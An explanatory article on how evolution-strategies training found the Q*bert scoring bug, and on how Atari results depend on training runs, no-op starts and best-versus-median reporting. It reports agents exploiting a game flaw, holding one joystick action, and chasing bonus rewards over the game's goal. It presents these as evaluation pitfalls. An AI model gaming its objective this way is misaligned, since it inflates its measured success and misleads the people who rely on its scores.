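# The Q*bert Scoring Bug and Outlier Runs in Evolution-Strategies Results on Atari

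## Atari scores, evolution strategies and two kinds of randomness

The Q*bert scoring bug is a flaw in a 1983 home version of the arcade game. Once triggered, it stops the game from advancing after the first pyramid, and the score rises rapidly. In February 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg reported in *Back to Basics* that a neural network had reached close to a million points this way. They had trained the network with an evolution strategy, a method that varies a network's parameters at random and moves towards the variants that score well. How much we can learn about the method from such a score depends on how researchers produce Atari scores and where chance affects them.

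### The emulator and the network

The test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). It is built on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari 2600 console of 1977. The ALE adds code that sends joystick movements to Stella and returns screen images and scores. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and 18 possible joystick inputs. The emulator can run about a hundred times faster than the original 60 frames a second.

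The reward at each moment is usually the change in the player's score, and an episode is one game, from reset to game over. Outside companies designed the games for human players, so no AI researcher could tailor them to a favourite algorithm, and every game produces a score that others can compare. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), a review of how the field had used the platform, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues warned that a high score does not necessarily show progress in AI. In some games a program can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human player would regard as the goal.

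A network plays by turning pictures into joystick movements. In the common method, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues followed, the program takes every fourth frame and merges it with the frame before, because Atari games flicker. It converts the result to grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four pictures so that movement is visible. The network takes in these 28,224 numbers and outputs one number for each available action. The program carries out the action with the highest number, holds it for four frames and starts over, which makes 15 decisions per second of play. The Freiburg network had about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which pictures lead to which action.

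Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. Taking the highest output every time makes the policy deterministic, which means the same four pictures always produce the same action.

### Q*bert on the Atari 2600

The player steers a small creature that hops diagonally around a pyramid of cubes. According to Arcade History's entry for cartridge PB5360, the Atari pyramid has six rows, one fewer than in the arcade, which makes 21 cubes. In the first rounds, hopping onto a cube changes it to the "destination" colour, and the round ends when every cube has that colour. Parker Brothers' *Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1983) lists 25 points for each cube and a bonus of 3,100 for each completed round. Completing the first round is therefore worth 525 + 3,100 = 3,625 points before any extras. At that rate, a million points would take about 276 rounds.

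In the manual's terms, the game has five levels of four rounds each, and the last level repeats for as long as the player survives. The Freiburg paper uses "level" for a single pyramid, so its "first level" is the manual's first round. In level 2, each cube needs two hops and turns an intermediate colour after the first. From level 3 on, hopping onto a finished cube undoes it.

The player starts with four lives and loses one by hopping off the edge or by colliding with a red ball, a purple ball or Coily, a snake that hatches when a purple ball reaches the bottom row and then chases the player. Flying discs sit beside the pyramid. If the player jumps onto one just as Coily closes in, the disc carries the player to the top and Coily falls into space, which earns 500 points. The player can also safely catch Sam, who changes cubes back to their old colours, for 300 points, and a green ball, which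 briefly freezes everyone else, for 100. According to the manual, the player gets an extra life after the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that.

The game speeds up from round to round, and timing matters a good deal. Machado and colleagues point out that a single wrong action can send the player off the pyramid. The controls are simple for a program, though. The *Qbert* documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used software library, lists only six of the console's 18 inputs for this game.

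### One iteration of an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy ignores nearly all of this detail. It plays a game with a given set of parameters and uses only the final score. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop that all evolution strategies share, which is to perturb the parameters, score the perturbed versions, combine the best ones into a new starting point, and repeat.

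A toy network has two parameters, currently (1.0, 1.0). The program makes four copies, adds a little random noise to each copy's parameters, and has each copy play one game.

| Copy | Parameters after the noise | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 0.9) | 400 | 2 |
| B | (0.9, 1.3) | 150 | 4 |
| C | (1.1, 1.2) | 700 | 1 |
| D | (0.7, 0.8) | 200 | 3 |

A simple version of the method keeps the best two copies, C and A, and averages their parameters to get a new centre, (1.15, 1.05). The program then draws four new perturbations around that centre and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times, without anyone having to work out why one copy did better than another.

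Other versions use all the copies and weight them by score, as OpenAI's blog post of the same title (2017) describes. In the toy case, that gives about (1.05, 1.07). If copy C had found a bug and scored 700,000, the weighted average would land almost exactly on C, at (1.10, 1.20). The average of the best two would stay the same, because C was already in first place. For this reason, many implementations replace scores with ranks. In an example from the illustrated guide *visual evolution strategies* (2017), 101 copies receive values from −0.50 for the worst to 0.50 for the best, however far apart their raw scores are. Ranking keeps one extreme score from dominating an update, but it doesn't help when researchers later average the raw scores of finished networks.

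Reinforcement learning, the more common approach, uses much more of what happens during a game. In the variant that OpenAI describes, the program records every picture, action and reward. It then uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each parameter affects a network's output, to make the actions that preceded a reward more likely. The blog post describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions, and evolution strategies as "guess and check" on parameters. An evolution strategy does not use the timing of rewards, so a network that scores 3,625 points in one minute and then loses all its lives ranks the same as one that takes ten minutes to reach that total.

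Training methods also differ in how they count large rewards. The deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 during training. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) observes that this makes a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 indistinguishable to the learner. In Q*bert, clipping gives the 3,100-point bonus the same value as recolouring one cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, so a copy that found a rich source of points immediately rose to the top of the ranking.

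### Training runs and evaluation rollouts

A training run is one complete training from a fresh random start. The initial parameters and every later perturbation are random, so a second run with the same settings but different random numbers produces a different network, and sometimes a very different style of play. After a run ends, the parameters stay fixed and researchers have the network play test games, called evaluation rollouts. Scores can also vary between rollouts, for reasons unrelated to how the training went.

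In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure variation across training runs separately from variation across rollouts of a fixed policy. Researchers have repeated both training and testing since the ALE was introduced. For their first learning benchmarks, Bellemare and colleagues ran 30 trials per game, each with 5,000 training games followed by 500 test games. Deep networks took far more computation to train, and the number of runs fell. Machado and colleagues note that the original DQN results came from a single independent trial. Small numbers of runs remain common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses three training seeds with ten test games each, so its 30 test games come from only three training runs.

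The two counts are not interchangeable, as an invented example shows. Two methods each have three training runs, and each trained network plays three test games.

| Method | Training run | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Mean of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| X | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| X | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Y | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
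| Y | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Y | 3 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |

The mean is the average score, and the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from it. Over all nine rollouts, both methods have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 424, although no game under either method ended with a score near 400. Method X produced one excellent network and two poor ones, each of which scored the same in every game, while Method Y produced three networks of equal quality whose scores varied widely from game to game. Someone planning to train once more would want to know which of these situations applies, but couldn't tell from "400 ± 424".

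Playing more test games does not fix this. Three thousand rollouts of X's run 1 would measure that network's average score very precisely, but estimating how often Method X produces such a network requires more training runs.

The median, the middle value once the scores are in order, is 100 for both methods. An outlier run, meaning a training run whose score lies far from those of other runs of the same method with the same settings, can change the mean a lot without changing the median. Run 1 of Method X is an outlier. If all three of that run's scores rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the method's mean would jump from 400 to 33,400 and its median would still be 100. The mean is the better guide to the total score from many training runs, provided the few runs available are representative, while the median is closer to the score from one ordinary run. With only three runs, though, it is very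 hard to tell whether an outlier occurs one time in three or one time in fifty.

The standard deviation has the same sensitivity. Chan and colleagues consider it inappropriate for training results, which often cluster around two separate levels. They instead use the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

### No-op starts

A trained network's scores would mostly not vary between test games on an unmodified ALE. The original console had no source of randomness, and in almost all games the emulator is also deterministic, so a given memory state and joystick input always lead to the same next state. If the policy is also deterministic, thirty test games will be identical.

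An agent can score well in games this predictable by memorizing actions. Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute, which stores sequences of actions and repeats the best one it has found so far, occasionally deviating at random. In a 2015 test, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The DQN team's remedy was the no-op start, in which the program sends the game a random number of idle steps ("no-ops"), usually between 0 and 30, before the network takes over. *First return, then explore* (2020) explains that enemies and items move during these steps. The network therefore starts from a slightly different situation, but from then on the game is as deterministic as before. Sticky actions extend the randomness to the whole game by making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one just chosen, but the Freiburg experiment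 did not use them.

If no-op starts are the only source of randomness, a deterministic network can play at most 31 different games, one for each number of idle steps from 0 to 30. *Go-Explore* (2019) collected scores for each of the 31 starts separately. If a researcher instead runs 30 rollouts and picks the number of idle steps at random each time, the rollouts will cover about 19 different starts on average, and the other 11 will repeat earlier games.

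In some games, even the 31 starts are equivalent. Machado and colleagues report that idle steps at the beginning have no effect in Freeway, and *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same for Breakout. The results for Q*bert are mixed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation for twelve sets of 30 test games, and the standard deviation is exactly zero in nine of them. In those nine sets, either the idle steps left the games in an equivalent state, or the differences never grew large enough to change the final score.

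In the remaining three sets, the starting moment did matter. Such a network always earns the same score from the same start, so its share of high-scoring rollouts reflects how many of the possible starting moments lead to a high score, rather than a fresh chance of success on each attempt.

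## 2017: the first deep neuroevolution results on Atari and the runs behind them

Deep neuroevolution, the training of deep neural networks with evolutionary methods, produced its first Atari results in 2017. OpenAI published its evolution strategy (OpenAI ES) in March. In December, researchers at Uber AI Labs published a genetic algorithm and a variant of OpenAI ES that rewards unusual behaviour. The teams compared their methods with reinforcement learning or plain ES on 12 to 51 games, and each method scored higher on some of them. It is hard to tell whether another training run would have produced similar scores, because the teams trained different numbers of networks and differed in how they chose which ones to report.

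### How OpenAI ES updates a network

OpenAI ES keeps one central set of parameters, θ. In each iteration, the program draws n random noise vectors ε, adds a small multiple σε of each one to θ, and has each perturbed network play a game. With Fᵢ for the score of the i-th network and α for the step size, the update is:

θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

The last bracket adds up the noise vectors, weighted by score, so θ moves towards the noise used in high-scoring games. The result estimates a gradient, the direction in which the average score of the perturbed networks rises fastest. Because the method increases an average, it can favour a region where every network does fairly well over one where a single network does brilliantly and its neighbours fail.

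OpenAI made the estimate less noisy with mirrored perturbations, which means the program tests both each noise vector and its negative. The program then replaces the scores with ranks. A toy network with two parameters and two mirrored pairs shows both steps.

| Copy | Noise added | Score | Value by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, −0.1) | 400 | 0.17 |
| Mirror of A | (−0.2, 0.1) | 200 | −0.17 |
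| B | (0.1, 0.2) | 700 | 0.50 |
| Mirror of B | (−0.1, −0.2) | 150 | −0.50 |

Multiplying each noise vector by its rank value and adding the results gives (0.17, 0.17), so both parameters increase. Pair B contributes the most because its two copies finished first and last.

OpenAI found that random changes to DeepMind's usual Atari network often produced a player that chose the same action whatever was on the screen. When most of the perturbed copies play like that, their scores give little information about how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI addressed this with virtual batch normalisation. At the start of training, the program sets aside a fixed batch of game pictures. It measures the network's internal signals on that batch and uses the measurements to rescale the same signals during play. Even a network with random parameters then reacts to small changes in the picture, and the perturbed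 copies try a wider range of actions.

The shared noise table speeds up training. Every processor holds the same large block of random numbers and takes each perturbation from some position in it. The processors therefore only need to exchange scores, one number per game, and each can reconstruct all the other perturbations and compute the same update. Perturbations sometimes overlap in the table, so they aren't strictly independent, but OpenAI did not find this to be a problem.

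### One published score for each game

The OpenAI team trained ES on 51 games, using the same settings for every game and stopping after a billion frames each. That is about 193 days of play at the console's normal speed, which 720 processors completed in about an hour. ES scored higher than the published results for A3C, a reinforcement learning method from DeepMind, in 23 games and lower in 28.

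Q*bert was one of the games where ES failed, averaging 147.5 points over ten games. The total of 1,475 points equals the reward for recolouring 59 cubes, or about six per game on a pyramid of 21. A2C, OpenAI's own variant of A3C, averaged 15,758.6 in the same kind of test, and HyperNEAT, an older evolutionary method, had reached 695. In Atlantis, however, ES averaged 1,267,410 points against 772,392 for A3C.

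The team reported no measure of spread for either ES score and didn't state how many Atari training runs they did. According to the caption of the results table, they averaged each score over "10 re-runs with up to 30 random initial no-ops". This probably means ten evaluation rollouts of one trained network, since no-op starts belong to test games. The wording is ambiguous because the same paper uses "reruns" for six complete training runs on simulated robots, but for those the team also stated the number of random seeds.

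If one trained network played all ten games, we can't infer from the Q*bert average how a second network would have done. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Conti, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber ran ES five times on Q*bert. Their median run averaged 1,075 points, about seven times OpenAI's 147.5. They used different settings from OpenAI's, so we can't attribute the gap to luck alone, but OpenAI's figure is still a poor guide to what ES can do on this game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues later wrote their own version of ES for the Freiburg comparison.

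### A genetic algorithm and random search

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes an even simpler method. Its genetic algorithm starts with a population of random networks, each of which plays one game. The program keeps the highest scorers as parents. It creates each new network by picking one parent at random and adding noise to its parameters, without averaging anything or estimating a gradient. The best network also passes unchanged into the next generation, a rule called elitism. The networks had over four million parameters. The population was 5,000 in the first version of the paper and 1,000, with 20 parents, in the revised version.

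Elitism makes this method sensitive to luck in a way that OpenAI ES isn't. In the first version, the best network kept its place and its old score, so a network that had one very good game could stay at the top until another beat that score. Such and colleagues knew that single games produce false positives. For reporting, they had the best network of each generation play 30 more games, took the highest of these averages as the result of the run, and published the median of five runs.

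Reporting the median keeps one freak run from distorting the published figure, but taking the highest average within each run can still inflate the score through luck. Suppose a run lasts 400 generations, the best network in every generation has a true average of 1,000 points, and the 30-game averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the 400 averages will then be about 1,150, roughly 150 points above any network's true average. In the revised version, the best network from each run played 200 further games, enough to cover practically every possible no-op start.

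The same team also ran random search as a baseline. They generated random networks, without selection or mutation, for about as many frames as the genetic algorithm (GA) used, and reported the best network found. The table gives medians of five runs for random search and the GA, both after about a billion frames. The DQN and ES scores come from earlier papers.

| Game | DQN | OpenAI ES | Random search | GA |
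|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 370 | 1,379 | 4,801 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −15,442 | −8,816 | −6,995 |
| Venture | 163 | 760 | 547 | 810 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 1,267,410 | 45,257 | 79,793 |

Random search beat DQN in four of the 13 games and beat OpenAI ES in three. The genetic algorithm beat random search in all 13, so selection and mutation helped.

The luckiest random-search result was on Frostbite, where the player has to jump up and down across moving rows of ice to build an igloo while avoiding enemies, and earns a large reward for entering the finished igloo. One random network did all this in a sequence of 17 actions and then repeated it on a harder level. It scored 3,620, more than twice the random-search median, and was found in less than an hour of searching. Such and colleagues suspected that the network was playing a fixed sequence of moves that happened to suit one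 starting position, so they tested it in 200 games with random no-op starts. Its median score was 3,170. Those 200 games can contain only about 31 different starts, but the result is good enough to rule out a single lucky game, so the luck was in drawing that network.

The genetic algorithm's Frostbite score doesn't depend on such a find. The score of 4,801 is the median of five runs, so at least three runs scored that much or more, about six times DQN's 797. At least three runs also scored −6,995 or better on Skiing, where scores are negative because time counts against the player. Such and colleagues knew of no algorithm that had beaten that score.

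On Skiing, the genetic algorithm passed DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection, and it did the same on Frostbite and Venture. Such and colleagues concluded that some of these games are easier than well-known methods' low scores had suggested. That seems right, and it also means that beating DQN on Skiing is weak evidence for evolution in particular, because random networks do it too.

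The comparisons have other weaknesses, most of which the authors acknowledged. DQN trained on 200 million frames, a fifth as many as the genetic algorithm. The A3C scores came from tests that began at positions sampled from human play instead of no-op starts. The authors also considered five runs on 13 games too few to establish whether the algorithms differ significantly.

### Best runs and median runs

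Uber's blog post on the genetic algorithm featured a Frostbite network that scored 10,500 and compared it with scores below 1,000 for DQN, A3C and ES. The genetic algorithm's median score on the game was 4,801 in the first version of the paper and 4,536 in the revised one. Both medians still beat the other algorithms' scores, but the featured network scored more than twice as high as either median.

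Conti and colleagues published both kinds of number for their method because they weren't sure which kind other papers used. They were concerned that ES can get stuck in a local optimum, a mediocre strategy from which every small change lowers the score. Novelty search tries to avoid this by ignoring the score and rewarding networks that behave differently from earlier ones. In the Atari version, a network's behaviour is the content of the console's 128 bytes of memory at every step of a game, though the network's only input is still the screen. Its novelty is the average distance to the ten most similar behaviours in an archive. NS-ES replaces the score with novelty in the ES update, while NSR-ES converts score and novelty to ranks and averages them.

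The team trained each method five times on 12 games. Some of the results:

| Game | Method | Best network from any run | Median of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | ES | 1,425 | 1,075 |
| Q*bert | NS-ES | 10,075 | 1,234 |
| Q*bert | NSR-ES | 4,160 | 1,400 |
| Breakout | ES | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| Breakout | NSR-ES | 124.3 | 10.6 |
| Frostbite | ES | 440 | 367 |
| Frostbite | NSR-ES | 3,326 | 2,979 |

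On Q*bert, the best NS-ES network scored about seven times as much as the best ES network and more than twice as much as the best NSR-ES network. By median, NS-ES was barely ahead of ES and behind NSR-ES. Completing the first pyramid earns a 3,100-point bonus, so a network that averages 1,234 points fails to complete it in most of its games, while one that averages 10,075 typically completes two or more pyramids. At least three of the five NS-ES runs ended at or below 1,234. One run, or possibly two, got much further, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell how many. Two months before the Freiburg paper, a single run on the same game could already make one method look several times better than another.

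The gap is even wider in Breakout, where the best NSR-ES network scored almost twelve times the median. In Frostbite, the best and median NSR-ES scores are close, and novelty raised the median eightfold, so Frostbite is much better evidence that novelty helps.

Chance in the test games can't explain gaps between best and median scores as large as those in Q*bert and Breakout. Conti and colleagues averaged the best network's score over ten games and the scores used for the medians over 30. In four of the 36 pairs of figures, the "best" score is lower than the median. In Gravitar, for example, ES has a best of 1,035 and a median of 1,129. A best run can't be worse than the median run on the same test, so these reversals must come from the differences between the two tests, and none exceeds about 8 percent.

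Conti and colleagues describe individual runs most closely for Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. ES learned to go to the bottom and shoot fish until the air ran out, and both its best and median scores were 960. All five NS-ES runs escaped this local optimum by learning to surface, but only three scored higher than ES, since surfacing takes time and NS-ES rewards novelty, not good shooting. NSR-ES, which also rewards score, reached a median of 2,330. OpenAI had reported ES agents that learned to surface, and Conti and colleagues attribute the difference to their settings.

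Such and colleagues found a clearer split between runs outside Atari, in a task where a small simulated robot had to reach a goal in a maze. The robot's reward depended only on its final distance from the goal, so entering either of two dead ends could increase it. In eight of ten runs, ES got stuck near the first dead end because it couldn't reliably pass through a narrow corridor. In the other two runs, it got through the corridor but then got stuck in the second dead end.

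The genetic algorithm also ended up in the second dead end, but the corridor didn't stop it. The paper explains that if a few perturbed robots get through the corridor and many others crash into the walls, the average reward falls, and the ES update moves the policy away from the corridor. A genetic algorithm can keep the robot that got through. The two methods therefore treat a rare success differently during training, before anyone decides which scores to publish.

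### A high score from one joystick position

Even a score that every run reproduces can come from play that hardly responds to the game. The best example comes from an evolutionary method without neural networks. In *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, Kelly and Heywood (2017) evolved teams of short programs. Each program computes a number, its bid, from parts of the screen, and the program with the highest bid determines what happens next. At first, every program is tied to one joystick action. Later mutations can link a program to another team instead, and the teams grow into a graph.

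Kelly and Heywood ran the method five times on each of 20 games in which DQN had failed to reach human level. The program graphs beat DQN in 15 of these games and also passed the human level in seven. The emulator used sticky actions, with a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action, which made the test conditions harder than OpenAI's or Uber's in that respect.

That kind of randomness does not hinder a player that always makes the same move. A team contains at least two different actions, but if one program always bids highest, the team only ever uses that program's action. In Centipede, selecting "up-right-fire" in every frame earns 12,890 points, compared with 8,390 for DQN and 11,963 for a professional human game tester. In OpenAI's results table, only HyperNEAT scored higher on Centipede, with 25,275, while OpenAI ES scored 7,784. OpenAI introduced virtual batch normalisation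 to prevent networks from always taking one action, but in Centipede such a player would have outscored the network that ES eventually produced.

In several other games, too, some of the random program graphs beat DQN before evolution had begun. These policies became more responsive as training went on, so the Centipede trick doesn't discredit the method, though it does make the comparison with the human tester invalid as a measure of skill on Centipede. Someone has to watch the game to find the problem, because holding one joystick position is so repeatable that repeating the training or averaging over more test games would not have revealed it. Unlike the Q*bert bug, the trick doesn't need a flaw in the program, only a scoring system that rewards constant fire from a good position.

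Selection also affected these results. In Video Pinball, the program graphs beat DQN during training, when each score was an average over five games, but scored below it in the final test.

### Why report the best network at all

Such and colleagues had a serious argument for paying attention to the best networks. The typical network in a random search is worthless, and the product of the search is the best network it finds. An hour of random sampling found a competent Frostbite player, which shows that good networks are common enough near the starting point for a dense search to find them. They also inferred from the genetic algorithm's success that better networks tend to lie close to good ones. An average over all the networks sampled would have hidden both findings. They suggested that it is sometimes better to search a neighbourhood densely and "select the best point found" than to follow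 a gradient.

OpenAI found that ES taught a simulated humanoid robot to walk in many ways, including sideways and backwards, that the team never saw with the reinforcement learning method it used for comparison. OpenAI took this as a sign that ES explores differently. If exploration is the claimed strength of ES, runs that produce different results are part of the evidence for it.

The argument is sound for someone who needs one good network for a fixed game and can train and test several. It is weaker for comparing algorithms, because the best result tends to improve with more runs. If a hypothetical method succeeds in one training run out of five on average, the best of five runs will be a success about 67 percent of the time, but the median run will be one only about 6 percent of the time. Whether the method appears to work therefore depends heavily on which of the two a team reports.

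The rate at which runs find the better strategy would be more useful than either figure, but five runs are too few to estimate it well. If exactly one of the NS-ES runs on Q*bert found that strategy, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extends from below 1 percent to about 72 percent. Conti and colleagues called all their Atari conclusions premature because they had too few runs.

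## February 2018: the Freiburg experiment and its results

OpenAI had used a specialised evolution strategy, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know how much the specialisation mattered. They compared a simpler method from the 1970s, which they called Canonical ES, with their own version of OpenAI ES on eight Atari games. The two methods performed about equally well overall. But on Q*bert, one of the three Canonical ES training runs produced a network that averaged 263,242 points, about 16 times as much as the next best run of either method.

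### How Canonical ES updates a network

Like OpenAI ES, Canonical ES keeps one central set of parameters, θ. In each iteration, the program makes λ perturbed copies (the offspring), has each of them play one game, and sorts them by score. It keeps the μ best as parents and moves θ by a weighted average of their noise vectors:

θ ← θ + σ · (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_μ ε_μ)

Here ε₁ is the noise vector of the highest-scoring offspring, ε₂ that of the runner-up, and so on, and σ is the size of the perturbations. The weight for rank i is:

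wᵢ = (log(μ + 0.5) − log(i)) / S

S is the sum of the numerators for all ranks from 1 to μ, so the weights add up to 1.

In the main comparison, μ was 50, which makes S 47.6. The numerator is 3.92 for the best offspring and 3.23 for the second best, so they get 8.2 percent and 6.8 percent of the weight. The tenth gets 3.4 percent, the fiftieth gets 0.02 percent, and those ranked lower get none.

Each offspring's weight depends only on its rank by score. If the best offspring earns a million points and the second best earns 9,000, their weights are still 8.2 and 6.8 percent.

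A single million-point game therefore moves the search only a little. Random perturbations of 1.7 million parameters have almost nothing in common with one another, so θ moves about 8 percent of the way towards the lucky offspring, which the program then discards. Uber's genetic algorithm would have carried that network into the next generation unchanged. Canonical ES keeps no such record, and if none of the next offspring find the bug, the jackpot has little further effect. For the network to learn the exploit, it has to recur among the offspring. Assuming that every game with the bug outscores every game without it, the weights add up as follows for λ = 798:

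| Offspring that trigger the bug | Share of all offspring | Combined weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 51% |
| 25 | 3.1% | 84% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 100% |

Ten offspring that hit the bug in the same iteration determine half of the update, and fifty determine all of it. The researchers gave a consistent account in a statement to The Register, quoted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert*. They said the network first had to learn, in many small steps, to nearly complete the first pyramid. They suspected that one offspring then hit the bug and received the highest weight, which slowly moved the search to a region where more and more offspring did the same.

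OpenAI ES also uses ranks, but it spreads its values evenly over all the offspring. With 798 offspring, the best one accounts for only about 0.25 percent of the total weight. OpenAI ES moves away from the noise vectors of low-scoring offspring, while Canonical ES ignores everything outside the top 50. This second difference is the one that mattered in Uber's maze, where the many robots that crashed in the corridor outweighed the few that got through. In theory, Canonical ES is therefore more likely to pick up a rare trick. It had one exploiting run out of three and OpenAI ES had none out of three, which is consistent with that idea but far too little evidence to confirm it.

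Canonical ES is otherwise OpenAI ES without mirrored pairs, the decay that pulls parameters towards zero, or the separate optimiser that turns a gradient estimate into a step. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept virtual batch normalisation and the shared noise table. They also tried a standard procedure for adjusting σ during training, but dropped it because it barely changed σ in the few thousand iterations they could run. They used a σ of 0.01, according to *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games* (Fuks, Awad and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same university. The initial parameters came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical perturbation was a fifth as large as a typical starting value.

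### Which games counted as good

Three choices about scoring influenced what the search could find.

Because the team did not clip rewards, the search favoured behaviour that scored the most points. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the mother ship, a bonus target that occasionally crosses the top of the screen, with 100 percent accuracy. In Alien, a network learned to pick up an item that made it invincible and then wait where enemies appear, collecting the reward for each one. It could not detect when the invincibility ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes pursued such rewards at the expense of the game's main objective.

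Each offspring played only one game, from a random no-op start. An offspring that could trigger the Q*bert bug from 8 starts out of 30 had about a 27 percent chance of doing so before the program discarded it, and otherwise looked like a poor player. Evaluating offspring on a single game makes the exploit harder to learn at first, but it also removes much of the pressure to make it reliable later. If all 798 offspring triggered the bug at that rate, about 213 would do so in each iteration, more than four times the number of parent places. Every parent would then be an exploiter, and their ranking would depend on each one's score in its single game. A network that triggered the bug more often would have a better chance of becoming a parent, but wouldn't receive a higher weight for its consistency.

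Finally, a game continued after the player lost a life. Some researchers end training episodes at the first death, which teaches a network to avoid dying but rules out strategies that sacrifice a life for points. The Freiburg team wanted to allow such strategies, and believed at first that it had found one in Q*bert, where a network repeatedly jumped off the pyramid to lure an enemy after it. (The published version of the paper gives a different explanation, that the game fails to count the lost life.)

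A game ended only when the player had no lives left or after 25,000 steps. If a step is one decision, held for four frames, 25,000 steps is almost 28 minutes of play. The limit also determined the size of the score. The paper reports that the exploit yielded close to a million points within the limit, or about 40 per step, so the same network would have scored roughly half as much with half the limit.

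### The design

The eight games were Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose them to cover a range of difficulty, from the simple Pong and Breakout to the complex Q*bert and Alien. They trained each method three times per game. The runs differed in their initial parameters, their perturbations and the 128 reference pictures for virtual batch normalisation, which the program collected by playing at random.

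Each run used 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor tested the current centre and the other 399 each handled two offspring, so λ was 798. The same work would have taken about five hours on 800 processors, so the paper labels these results "5 hours". The team also saved each network after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first, and labelled it "1 hour". This made the results comparable with OpenAI's, which also came from a billion frames.

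According to Fuks and colleagues, each run took 4,000 processor hours. Testing two methods three times on each of eight games required 48 runs, or about 22 years of work for a single processor. Three runs per method on each game is few, but adding one more of each would have taken another 64,000 processor hours.

After training, each network played 30 evaluation rollouts with up to 30 random no-op steps. The team sorted each method's three runs by mean score and paired them across methods, best with best, middle with middle and worst with worst. They then compared the two sets of 30 scores in each pair with a Mann-Whitney U test, which uses the ranks of the values. After 5 hours, Canonical ES was significantly better in 9 of the 24 pairs and significantly worse in 7, and the other 8 counted as ties. Canonical ES had improved significantly since the 1-hour mark in 16 of 24 cases.

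Canonical ES had the higher mean score in all three pairs for both Alien and Q*bert, and OpenAI ES had the higher mean score in all three for both Beam Rider and Space Invaders. The authors concluded that the simple Canonical ES was competitive with the specialised OpenAI ES. This modest claim doesn't depend on the exploit.

### The Q*bert scores

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 30 rollouts for every run in the main Q*bert comparison.

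| Training time | Method | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI ES (Freiburg version) | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
| 1 hour | Canonical ES | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| 5 hours | OpenAI ES (Freiburg version) | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |
| 5 hours | Canonical ES | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

No network showed the exploit after 1 hour. The highest score was 8,275, and each network earned the same score in all 30 of its games. Even the worst Canonical ES run had collected at least one completion bonus. Two of the three OpenAI ES runs had not, since they scored less than the 3,100 points that one bonus is worth.

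The team sorted the runs separately at each training time, so the columns don't follow individual runs. The network that later found the bug could have been any of the three Canonical ES networks in the 1-hour row.

After 5 hours, the scores of all three Canonical ES networks varied with the start, while those of the OpenAI ES networks still didn't. In the middle run, the variation was trivial. Q*bert scores are multiples of 25, and the published mean and standard deviation fit only if 28 games scored 16,675 points and two scored 16,650, a difference of one recoloured cube. In the worst run, the standard deviation was about four-fifths of the mean, so some starts led to much higher scores than others.

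Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that 22 of the best run's 30 rollouts "yield a low score". In the other eight, the network triggered the bug and scored nearly a million points. The notes that accompany the code give the same count in the copy that the GitHub user liorfuks posted as *meta_pop*. They advise anyone who wants to see the exploit to rerun the program until it appears. The figure of 263,242 is an average of the high and low scores, so it isn't typical of either group.

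### Runs with other values of μ

The main comparison includes only three Canonical ES runs on Q*bert, but the team trained more. Before settling on μ = 50, they tested six values (10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400) with three runs each, for a total of 18 Canonical ES runs per game. A smaller μ gives one lucky offspring more influence. By the same formula, the best offspring gets 28 percent of the weight with μ = 10 and 1.5 percent with μ = 400. The best value differed from game to game, but the team used 50 for all of them.

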